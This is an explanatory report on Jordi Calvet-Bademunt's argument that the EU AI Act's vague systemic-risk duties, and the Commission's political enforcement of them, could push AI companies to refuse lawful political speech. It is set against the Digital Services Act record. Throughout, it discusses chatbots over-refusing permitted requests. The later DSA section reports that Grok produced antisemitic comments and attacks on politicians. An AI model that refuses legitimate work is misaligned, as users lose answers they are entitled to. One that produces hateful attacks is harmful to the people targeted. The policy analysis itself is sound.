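# Jordi Calvet-Bademunt on the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules and free speech

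## What does the AI Act require of the most capable models, and what is the objection?

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable AI models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, who studies free-speech policy, argues that this duty could lead AI companies to restrict lawful but contested speech, because the Act describes the risks vaguely, a political body (the European Commission) enforces it, and the threat of fines gives companies a reason to refuse too many requests. In *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, Calvet-Bademunt (2024) asked whether a model would create a systemic risk by generating text that promotes a protest, criticises the government or opposes abortion.

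Calvet-Bademunt is a senior research fellow at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, where he is also a visiting scholar. He is a former official of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and holds a law degree from the College of Europe. Jacob Mchangama founded the think tank and directs it. It calls itself independent and nonpartisan, but it does advocacy as well as research, with a stated mission to "reaffirm freedom of expression as the foundation of free and thriving societies". Two foundations, the Rising Tide Foundation and the Swedish Postcode Lottery Foundation, paid for its large AI report of October 2025, with support from Vanderbilt. The web page for its *That Violates My Policies* lists no AI company among the sponsors. The think tank has criticised US as well as EU policy, telling the US Federal Trade Commission in July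 2026 that the commission's proposed policy on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would violate the First Amendment.

### The rules for general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act sorts AI systems by use, with stricter rules for one that screens job applicants than for one that filters spam. Large models such as the one behind ChatGPT fit that scheme badly, because the same model can do either job. When such models appeared in late 2022, lawmakers rushed to add rules for them, according to *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog.

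Those rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can perform many tasks. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, with some exemptions for open-source models. A second, heavier set of duties applies only to providers of models "with systemic risk".

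The Act assigns a model to that upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also assign a model below the threshold to the upper tier.

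In May 2024, *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) reported that commentators placed OpenAI's GPT-4, and perhaps Google's Gemini, above the threshold. By that August, an analysis that Calvet-Bademunt cited counted eight models above it, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral. The threshold is unrelated to speech, but it covers the largest models, which power the most widely used chatbots. A rule aimed at unusual capabilities therefore also governs the tools people use to ask ordinary political questions.

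Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through negative effects, actual or "reasonably foreseeable", on any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products that other firms build on it.

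Article 55 of the Act then gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- to evaluate the model by standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks;
- to track and document serious incidents, and to report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
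- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

The free-speech objection concerns the second duty. Under Article 55, the provider must work out which risks its model poses and decide what to do about them, and the AI Office judges whether that was enough. The article doesn't list outputs that a model may or may not produce. Some measures, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, don't affect users' conversations, but a provider can also change the answers directly by training the model to decline certain requests or by filtering what it writes.

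The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules intentionally or through negligence. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The Commission can also order a provider to take mitigating measures and, as a last resort, to withdraw a model from the EU market.

### The Code of Practice

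A provider could not easily tell from Article 55's short text how much assessment or mitigation would satisfy the AI Office. The Act therefore called for a Code of Practice, a voluntary document setting out how providers can comply until the EU has agreed formal technical standards. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. The three drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that more than 1,400 stakeholders had contributed by then, drawn from industry, academia, civil society and rightsholders. In November 2024, a few days before the first draft appeared, Calvet-Bademunt wrote that he was one of the participants.

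The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk, and it applies only to providers of models in the upper tier. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

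Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that providers that do not sign the Code are still bound by the Act, but may report on their compliance in another way. They must then demonstrate, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin puts it, "how other measures ensure compliance", whereas signatories can point to a text that the Commission has already approved. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

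Before the Code existed, Calvet-Bademunt predicted that companies would see "little incentive to deviate from this Code" for the sake of free expression, least of all for unpopular speech. Meta's refusal shows that a large provider can stay out, but it is weak evidence against his prediction because Meta's stated reasons concerned legal risk and the scope of the Act. If providers follow the Code closely, they would also adopt any safeguards for lawful speech written into it. Calvet-Bademunt urged the drafters to include such safeguards and did not ask for the Act's repeal.

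### When the duties and the fines began

The rules came into force in stages. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a summary by the network of European museum organisations, sets out the timetable as it stood in 2025:

| Date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines |
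| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |

Signatories of the Code had a period of grace in the first year, provided that they worked towards compliance in good faith.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but mostly outside the rules for the most capable models. In June the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which its supporters presented as simplification. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had mostly given itself more time. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, but kept the dates for general-purpose models. On that timetable, the power to fine a model's provider had existed for only four months at the start of December 2026. Calvet-Bademunt published most of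 his criticism before then, so it consists largely of predictions about enforcement. He drew his evidence from an older law with a similar duty.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, and it has applied in full since February 2024. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and mitigate systemic risks, under the Commission's supervision. The DSA does not expressly define systemic risk but lists four areas of it, as set out by the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research centre at the European University Institute: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and two others that cover such matters as elections, public security, public health and the protection of minors. The second area names freedom of expression, which the AI Act's definition of systemic risk does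 not. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* treats the duties under the two laws as a single regulatory approach, distinct from other risk-based rules in EU law. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata wrote in 2024 that a stand-alone chatbot in principle falls outside the DSA, because the law covers services that carry or host other people's content. The DSA's risk rules do apply when a company builds a model into a very large platform or search engine, as Google did with the AI-written summaries above its search results. Under the AI Act's preamble, a model that meets those rules is presumed to meet the AI Act's duties too, "unless significant systemic risks not covered by" the DSA emerge.

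### The works in which the critique appears

Calvet-Bademunt developed the argument over more than two years, partly with co-authors. He and Mchangama had already examined the usage policies of six AI systems, and the systems' answers to contentious prompts, in a study of February 2024. The works that bear on the EU's rules followed:

- May 2024: *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*, which Calvet-Bademunt and Barata published in Tech Policy Press. Joan Barata is a specialist in human rights and media law, and a former senior fellow at the think tank. The article makes two of the three objections, to vague terms and to a political enforcer.
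- November 2024: *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era*, by Calvet-Bademunt alone, also in Tech Policy Press. It adds the third objection, that fines and damage to reputation push companies towards over-restriction, meaning the refusal or removal of lawful content to avoid trouble.
- June 2025: *Who Decides What's Good for Society?*, an essay that Calvet-Bademunt wrote for The Bedrock Principle, the think tank's blog. It takes up generative AI inside platforms and search engines, where the DSA applies.
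- October 2025: *That Violates My Policies*, a report that Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) led. Isabelle Anzabi is a research associate at the think tank. The three also drafted the chapter on the EU. The report ranks six jurisdictions by how well they protect speech in generative AI and places the EU second, with 91.3% against 93.8% for the United States, while it criticises "poorly defined 'systemic risk' provisions".
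- October 2026: a second edition of the report, and an article for The Conversation, Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*. The two editions together cover 12 countries and regions. In the article he writes that governments often control what models can say through existing rules, such as national-security laws, rather than through new AI laws. He adds that many companies apply the same policies worldwide, so that rules made abroad may shape the answers American voters get.

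## Are the Act's risk categories too vague to protect lawful speech?

Calvet-Bademunt's first objection is to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. In November 2024, he wrote that providers "will presumably struggle to determine" which effects on society as a whole are negative and foreseeable. He added that they may also struggle when the interests listed in the definition conflict, as free expression and public security often do.

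### The definition, phrase by phrase

The sentence first requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, a harm that a basic chatbot could also cause doesn't qualify.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", due to either the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A chatbot with tens of millions of European users has reach regardless of what it writes about. Because foreseeable effects count, a provider has to predict harm as well as observe it.

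The definition then names five interests that a model might damage, and some are much easier to measure than others. Damage to public health can be measured by illness and deaths. Public security covers riots and terrorist attacks, but Calvet-Bademunt pointed out that governments also cite it when they shut down the internet. Fundamental rights include privacy and non-discrimination as well as free expression, and one person's exercise of a right can limit another's. There is no agreed way to measure harm to "the society as a whole". Opponents and supporters of legal abortion would disagree about whose leaflets harm society, and the Act gives a provider no way to settle the disagreement.

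The AI Act and the Digital Services Act attach the idea of systemic risk to a wide range of public and private interests. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, describes this use of risk as unprecedented in EU law. Earlier laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, used risk to scale a company's duties up or down.

The last condition is that the risk can spread "at scale across the value chain". A bad answer in one conversation does not meet this condition, but a fault that passes into every product built on the model might.

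When Calvet-Bademunt asked whether a call to protest could be a systemic risk, he quoted the definition without its first and last conditions. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter regard the first condition as the core of the definition. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they add that they wrote for only about 5 to 15 providers. That small number does little to reassure a free-speech critic, because those companies run the most widely used chatbots, so the first condition's limit on which risks count matters more.

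### A call to protest as a test case

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write posts urging people to march against a pension reform. A provider that applied the definition strictly could decide that this fails the first condition, that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities, because much weaker models can write such posts, and so can the organisers. The same reasoning applies to Calvet-Bademunt's other examples (criticising the government, taking a side on Israel and Palestine, opposing abortion) as long as each is a single request for ordinary text.

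The case becomes harder if the organiser wants 100,000 messages, each adapted to what the recipient fears about retirement. A more capable model may do that job better, and every campaign tool built on the model would inherit the ability. The provider would then have to decide:

- whether the march threatens public security, which depends on the chance of violence and on whether a blocked road counts as harm;
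- how to weigh the marchers' rights to assemble and speak against the rights of people whom the march might endanger;
- whether mass persuasion about pensions damages society or is a normal part of democratic politics;
- what to do about it, from refusing all protest material to refusing only calls for violence, limiting bulk use, or doing nothing.

Article 55 settles none of these points. The definition protects lawful speech better than Calvet-Bademunt's quotation suggests, but that protection depends almost entirely on reading "specific to" strictly. Once a request plausibly involves advanced capabilities, the rest of the definition is little help to a provider.

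In October 2025 the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned that chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" when they advised people how to vote. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) report in *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* that the authority suggested such advice might violate the AI Act and sent its findings to the Commission. They objected that Europeans routinely read partisan newspapers that tell them how to vote, and asked why a chatbot should meet a stricter standard of neutrality. The warning shows that an official body could connect lawful political content with the Act, but the Dutch authority does not enforce the systemic-risk rules, so its view doesn't establish what they mean. On the drafters' reading, the complaint would probably fail unless the skewed advice came from capabilities that only the most advanced models have.

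Calvet-Bademunt also objected that the definition, unlike the DSA, does not mention freedom of expression, and he noticed the same omission in the Commission's public consultation on the Code. The omission has little legal effect, because the definition covers "fundamental rights", which include free expression under Article 11 of the EU Charter. It could matter more in practice if compliance staff give less weight to a right that isn't on their checklist.

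### The three-part test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets a three-part test for limits on speech. A limit must be "prescribed by law", serve a legitimate aim such as public safety or the rights of others, and be "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, a limit must be proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than the aim requires. Article 52 of the EU Charter sets similar conditions and adds that a limit must respect the essence of the right.

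The Charter binds the EU's institutions, including the Commission when it enforces the AI Act. The EU has not joined the Convention, but the Charter must protect any right found in both texts at least as well as the Convention does. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, has held since 1976 that free expression covers ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

The first part of the test, legality, requires a law clear enough for people to foresee how it will affect them. Article 55 makes this difficult because it doesn't ban any specific answer, so users cannot tell from it which answers a provider will withhold. A law that banned chatbots from arguing against abortion would be clear, but it would almost certainly fail the necessity part of the test.

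In their October 2025 chapter on the EU, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues called it "doubtful" that the systemic-risk duties in the AI Act and the DSA, "in their current state", satisfy the requirements of legality and proportionality. They did not call the duties unlawful. They relied on work on the DSA by Agustina Del Campo, Nicolás Zara and Ramiro Álvarez Ugarte, legal scholars at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires.

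Those scholars see a "fundamental tension" between the DSA's risk-based approach and the legality principle. Under a conventional speech law, a court can compare a statement with the law's description of what people may not say. A risk-based law instead describes outcomes to avoid and leaves companies to work out which speech might contribute to them.

Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte object on proportionality grounds that the law leaves the balancing to companies, which then measure a restriction against the risk they want to reduce instead of the law's legitimate aim. A platform trying to reduce false posts, for instance, could count every deleted falsehood as a success without asking whether the deletion made anyone safer. In *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* (2025), they later proposed ways to restore human rights to a central place in such regulation.

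The proportionality argument applies almost as well to the AI Act, since Article 55 also leaves the choice of measures to the company. The legality argument is weaker because the AI Act, unlike the DSA, expressly defines systemic risk. That definition gives a provider grounds for excluding some risks, even if the five interests it lists remain open-ended.

A legal challenge would face other obstacles. When the chapter appeared, neither the Strasbourg Court nor the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on whether free expression covers text that a model generates. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues argue that it should, because users who direct a model to express an idea are exercising their own freedom of expression, and because people have a right to receive information. For the second argument they cite Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* (2025), which suggests that the listener's standpoint may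 fit AI output better than the speaker's. A Council of Europe committee adopted guidance on the subject in December 2025 (*CDMSI adopts Guidance Note on generative AI implications for freedom of expression*, 2026), but guidance cannot settle the question as a judgment would.

A challenger would also have to show that the law led a private company to refuse a request. The three-part test governs what public authorities do, and a provider may decline requests for commercial reasons. The link would be clear if the Commission ordered a company to block a kind of answer, but it is harder to prove when the company acts on its own estimate of what the AI Office wants.

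The Strasbourg Court's past judgments also make the outcome uncertain. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues criticize the court for giving governments wide latitude over hate speech and accepting vague national laws, and they expect it to treat AI-generated content the same way. If they are right, the court might well tolerate the AI Act's vagueness too, at least for hateful content. It has been more protective of inaccurate statements. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), it held that the Convention does not forbid people to discuss information they strongly suspect is untrue.

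### What he asked of the Code's drafters

In November 2024, Calvet-Bademunt asked the Code's working group on identifying risks to adequately consider freedom of expression. He proposed using these human-rights standards as a guide. They would require companies to publish clear and detailed usage policies and to justify each restriction on speech.

His requests to the group on technical measures were more specific. He asked that restrictions inside a model go no further than necessary. He preferred to address misinformation and hate speech through counterspeech (answering a claim instead of suppressing it), debunking, and "prebunking" (warning people about a falsehood before they meet it). He wanted journalists and researchers to be able to use models to study controversial topics, and users to be able to explore political questions freely. He gave China as an example to avoid, because its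 internet regulator reportedly tests whether models' answers "embody core socialist values".

### What the final Code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned the statutory definition into a procedure. A provider that signs the Code first lists the risks its model might pose. The Code lists five types of risk, one for each of the Act's five interests, and gives examples on which the signatory "will draw". The examples range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes, and include "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content". The signatory then uses the Act's conditions about capability, market impact and spread to decide which of the listed risks are systemic.

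Four "specified" risks must always go forward: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the Code in the same way. For every systemic risk, the provider analyses how likely and how severe the harm is, decides whether the level is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. The parts of the Code that bear on speech therefore have different force:

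| Item in the Code | What a signatory must do |
|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Always assess it as a systemic risk, and mitigate it if the level is unacceptable |
| Hateful, radicalising or false content | Consider it when listing possible risks, and go further only if it proves systemic |
| Freedom of expression and information | Consider risks to it on the same terms |
| A model's ability to persuade, or tendency to produce misinformation | Take it into account as a possible source of systemic risk |

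The EU chapter by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues is inconsistent about how the Code treats radicalising content. In discussing hate speech, they write that the Code identifies "hateful" and "radicalizing" content as risks that "should be addressed and mitigated". In discussing elections, they write that companies "should consider mitigating" false and radicalising content. The second description is closer to what the Code requires. A signatory must consider such content as a possible risk, but must reduce it only if it meets the definition of a systemic risk.

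Their concern about the wording is still reasonable. The Code lists "illegal" content separately from "hateful", "radicalising" and "false" content, so the last three evidently include lawful material. EU law requires member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred on grounds such as race and religion, but much offensive speech does not amount to incitement. In their November article, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argued that "hateful" and "radicalising" could cover legitimate views on immigration, Gaza or gender identity.

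The examples also fit awkwardly with the strict reading of the definition. The list includes false and hateful text, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, none of which requires a frontier model. Perhaps the drafters expected signatories to consider these risks and discard most of them, but a cautious provider could take the list as a sign of what the AI Office cares about. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, found "a lack of clarity" about what a signatory's risk framework should contain, because the final text had cut detail in favour of general principles.

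Calvet-Bademunt got part of what he had asked for, since the Code names freedom of expression. Samwald and colleagues also included a principle of proportionality and encouraged targeted safeguards that preserve a model's useful abilities. Their example comes from biology, where a provider should reduce the danger of weapons without unduly weakening medical uses. The Code's opening principles and its lists of risks contain no comparable example about political speech and no preference for counterspeech over refusal.

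Even the mention of free expression may do little to protect lawful speech. It could require a provider to consider whether its model threatens open debate, for example by helping a government censor. But excessive refusals fit the definition of systemic risk poorly, because refusing a request takes no advanced capability, so a provider could conclude that they are not a systemic risk.

### Harmful manipulation

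Of the four specified risks, harmful manipulation is the closest to ordinary political speech. The Code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The description emphasises long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and it mentions harm to democratic processes.

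This category would apply to the pension campaign with its 100,000 tailored messages. Election campaigns also try to change the beliefs of large populations, and they do it by persuasion. The word "distortion" separates manipulation from campaigning, but the description doesn't explain how to tell a distorted belief from one changed by a good argument. Deception is a firmer test. A provider that concentrated on false identities, invented evidence and hidden influence could address the risk without restricting open advocacy.

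Calvet-Bademunt has not pressed this worry about the harmful manipulation category. The EU chapter's sections on hate speech and elections criticise the Code's references to hateful, radicalising and false content but do not discuss harmful manipulation. His November 2025 article with Mchangama does not discuss it either. The omission is surprising because manipulation is the only speech-related risk that every signatory must assess.

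The chapter disputes how much harm AI has done to elections. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues cite the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who examined 78 election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) from 2024 and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. If the harm is small, a restriction is harder to justify as necessary. But a study of fakes that people circulated in 2024 is weak evidence about private, personalised persuasion by the much stronger models of 2026.

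### Critics who wanted broader duties

Other groups thought the Code protected fundamental rights too little. The third draft, from March 2025, moved many risks to a list "for potential consideration". In April, 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that fundamental rights now appeared only "on an informational basis" and that providers could treat such risks as optional. The human-rights group WITNESS made a similar complaint, recalling in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it had asked the Commission to correct an "overly narrow and easily circumvented definition of systemic risk".

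The final text partly accommodated these critics by requiring signatories to draw on the examples when they list possible risks. That change also strengthened the passage Calvet-Bademunt objects to. It covers privacy, discrimination and child abuse material as well as hateful and false content, so deleting the passage to protect controversial speech would weaken safeguards that have little to do with political debate. Drafters could address both complaints by keeping the list and limiting its last part to illegal content.

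### The case for open wording

Lawmakers had a reason to avoid a closed list of harms. AI's abilities change within months, and a list written in 2024 would soon have missed some. Samwald and colleagues make this argument in the Code, where they ask signatories to interpret its terms by their purpose so that the chapter stays "effective, relevant, and future-proof" as AI rapidly develops.

That method of interpretation weakens protection for speech because the stated purpose is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which gives a provider in doubt reason to include a risk. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is not a reason to ignore a danger. However, signatories should resolve doubts about the risk lists by considering the probability and severity of a harm, and the Act's definition. On that basis, a remote chance that a protest leaflet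 leads to disorder would count for little.

Calvet-Bademunt's demands have grown since the Code appeared. In 2024 he asked for safeguards within the system. The EU chapter of October 2025 cited his June essay *Who Decides What's Good for Society?* and repeated his concerns about vagueness. A month later, he and Mchangama called on the EU to "narrow or remove" the systemic-risk provisions in both laws. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act mostly concerned other matters.

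The chairs who drafted the Code proposed a less drastic remedy in July 2025. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, they asked the Commission to say in its enforcement priorities that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". This would exclude nearly all of Calvet-Bademunt's original examples without changing the Act. It would not settle how much lawful campaigning could count as harmful manipulation, because more capable models may be better at persuasion.

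## How much discretion does the Commission have, and what does the Digital Services Act show?

If a provider and the AI Office disagree about when campaigning becomes harmful manipulation, the provider has to satisfy the office or risk a fine. Calvet-Bademunt objects that the office belongs to a political institution. In May 2024, he and Barata pointed out that it sits in DG Connect, the Commission department that also enforces the DSA, and that one commissioner supervises both. That commissioner was then Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister, and is now Henna Virkkunen, a former Finnish minister.

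Calvet-Bademunt accepted that "very competent technical teams" may do the daily work, and he did not accuse the staff of bias. But he argued that a commissioner with a political career can make enforcement look less neutral. Vague terms increase the danger because they let a commissioner present a political preference as a reading of the law.

He singled out "public security" and "safety" in the Act's definition, two reasons governments often give for shutting down the internet. A government facing unrest can describe posts about it as part of the threat. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata gave a European example from May 2024, when France blocked TikTok during riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The case shows how a European government used security arguments, but it doesn't show how the Commission would interpret the AI Act.

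EU constitutional law offers some support for the institutional argument. In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo argues that both laws delegate political discretion, because companies weigh public interests against each other and only the Commission supervises them. Palumbo relies partly on the Meroni doctrine, which comes from a 1958 judgment and limits how much discretion EU institutions may give to other bodies. The doctrine also limits the choices the EU can leave to an agency, so an independent regulator would be a difficult remedy. More precise legislation would avoid that problem.

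### Breton's warnings to platforms

Calvet-Bademunt's evidence that the danger is real comes from four episodes under the DSA:

| Date | What Breton did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Said platforms could face shutdowns if they did not curb problematic content during riots in France | 66 civil-society organisations objected, and he softened the statement |
| October 2023 | Sent letters to Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube about the war between Israel and Hamas | Critics objected that he had conflated disinformation with illegal content |
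| Late 2023 | Reportedly pressed DSA staff to investigate X | Investigations began within weeks, and Politico reported the pressure in February 2024 |
| August 2024 | Warned X about its duties shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live | Civil-society groups protested in two letters, and Breton resigned in September |

Breton overstated the Commission's powers when he spoke of shutdowns. EU Law Analysis (2025), a legal blog, describes "a very high threshold" for banning a platform under the DSA. Essentially, the company must have refused to remove illegal content, and a court must be involved. Lawful posts would not meet that threshold, even if officials considered them inflammatory.

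The letters of October 2023 and August 2024 contained no such threat, but they blurred the distinction between illegal and merely unwelcome speech. Before the Trump interview, Breton told X that the Commission was monitoring content that "may incite violence, hate, and racism", including in election debates and interviews. EFF, a US digital-rights group, replied that newsworthy speech is "not in itself a systemic risk". It also asked what X could do about a conversation that had not yet happened, other than impose general monitoring and disproportionate restrictions.

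The reported pressure on DSA staff is potentially the most serious episode, because it led to formal investigations. It is also the hardest to verify, since Politico relied on four unnamed officials. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata took no position on whether the investigations had merit.

Breton's resignation is weak evidence that the Commission corrected itself. He left in a dispute with the Commission's president over his reappointment, and Calvet-Bademunt concluded that both laws remained open to misuse.

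### What the Commission has formally decided

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for transparency failures, not for leaving lawful opinions online. In July 2026, it approved the company's plan to fix them, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Musk is trying to overturn the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join him.

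Other formal steps come closer to lawful speech. In CSIS's *Does the EU’s Digital Services Act Violate Freedom of Speech?*, Richard Wennberg cites a 2024 investigation into whether Facebook and Instagram had done enough about disinformation before elections. The investigation covered deceptive advertisements and covert Russian campaigns, which often deceive people about who is speaking.

The Commission's election guidelines of April 2024 are broader. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note that the guidelines recommend that platforms "significantly decrease the reach and impact" of AI-generated disinformation or misinformation. Much misinformation is lawful, and the person who posts it may believe it. The guidelines are not binding, but they are better evidence for Calvet-Bademunt's argument than one commissioner's letters because the Commission issued them as an institution.

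### The defence of the DSA

Defenders of the DSA reply that it regulates how platforms make decisions, not which opinions people may express. HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* (2026), a post from a Berlin institute for internet research, points out that censorship in German law means state control of media before publication. Under the DSA, a platform must explain why it removed a post, and the user can challenge the decision, first with the platform and then before an outside body. Platforms must also give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", such as consumer groups or police, but these organisations cannot order a removal.

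The European Conservative's *Censorship Creep*, a hostile account, reports that Virkkunen defended the law by saying that platforms made 99% of removals between September 2023 and April 2024 under their own rules. The figure suggests that officials rarely order removals, but Calvet-Bademunt worries about indirect pressure. If a platform tightened its rules to satisfy the Commission, the resulting removals would count towards the 99%.

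HIIG concedes part of this point, warning that the risk duties can turn social conflicts into compliance processes in which companies, auditors and regulators decide which speech carries an acceptable risk. It wants regulators to tell platforms that careless removal of lawful posts can be a systemic risk. That would give companies a reason to measure how often they wrongly remove posts as well as how often they wrongly leave them up.

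Political pressure can also push the Commission towards restraint. Tech Policy Press's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* called an official report on the DSA "inherently political". The report's EU authors had repeatedly defended the law as good for free speech while the Commission faced American accusations of censorship and calls for deregulation.

### Does the comparison carry over to AI models?

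The Commission enforces a similar duty under both the AI Act and the DSA, but the two laws govern different activities. A platform that deletes a post removes speech that someone has already published, while if a chatbot declines to write the post, the user can still write it or try another model. However, a user who is refused has fewer remedies, because Article 55 of the AI Act contains nothing like the DSA's rights to an explanation and an appeal.

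Providers can challenge a fine in the EU courts and invoke the Charter there. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 also lets them respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings and provides for access to the file (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026).

These safeguards work best against formal decisions. A company cannot ask a court to annul a commissioner's speech, and it may find it easier to adjust its model than to argue. Most of the Breton episodes were informal, so judicial review addresses only part of Calvet-Bademunt's argument. Public protest helped in 2023, but the protesters knew what Breton had said. They could not protest if an official made the same suggestion to a provider in private.

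### ChatGPT and Grok under the DSA

When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues published their EU chapter in October 2025, the Commission was still considering whether the DSA's heaviest duties should apply to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

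It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it is based on the search function's 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, so the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

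If they are right, the DSA may matter more than the AI Act for the political requests that worry Calvet-Bademunt. The DSA has no equivalent of the AI Act's condition about advanced capabilities, so OpenAI's risk assessment might still cover a protest leaflet that a weak model could write. But the DSA expressly protects freedom of expression and media pluralism. It also lets approved researchers request company data, which they could use to study excessive refusals as well as harmful answers.

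Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, comes under the DSA differently, because X has built it into a social network that the law already covers. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic comments and attacks on European politicians. Poland's government asked the Commission to investigate, and the Commission called X in to discuss it. Some of the insults may have been lawful, so the episode is directly relevant to Calvet-Bademunt's concern, although the meeting itself was not a finding that X had broken the law.

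The Commission later opened a DSA investigation into sexualised images made with Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users had used it to alter photographs of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in early December 2026. Child abuse images are illegal, and EU law also requires member states to criminalise intimate deepfakes that people make and share without consent. The investigation is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission treats lawful opinions. Vergnolle has the opposite worry, that regulators who cannot enforce the law in such a case will struggle with more contested content.

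### The Dutch warning about voting advice

The Dutch Data Protection Authority complained that chatbots, including those of OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, gave biased and unreliable voting advice. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt compared chatbots with partisan newspapers and asked how anyone could measure neutrality neutrally. They likened the complaint to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", since in both cases officials objected to the political content of a model's answers.

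They instead proposed a wider choice of models, including open-source ones, so that no company or authority could impose a single political outlook. They also asked what a less liberal government might do with a term as vague as "systemic risk". As a warning, they cited a Turkish court's decision in July 2025 to partly block Grok over insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values.

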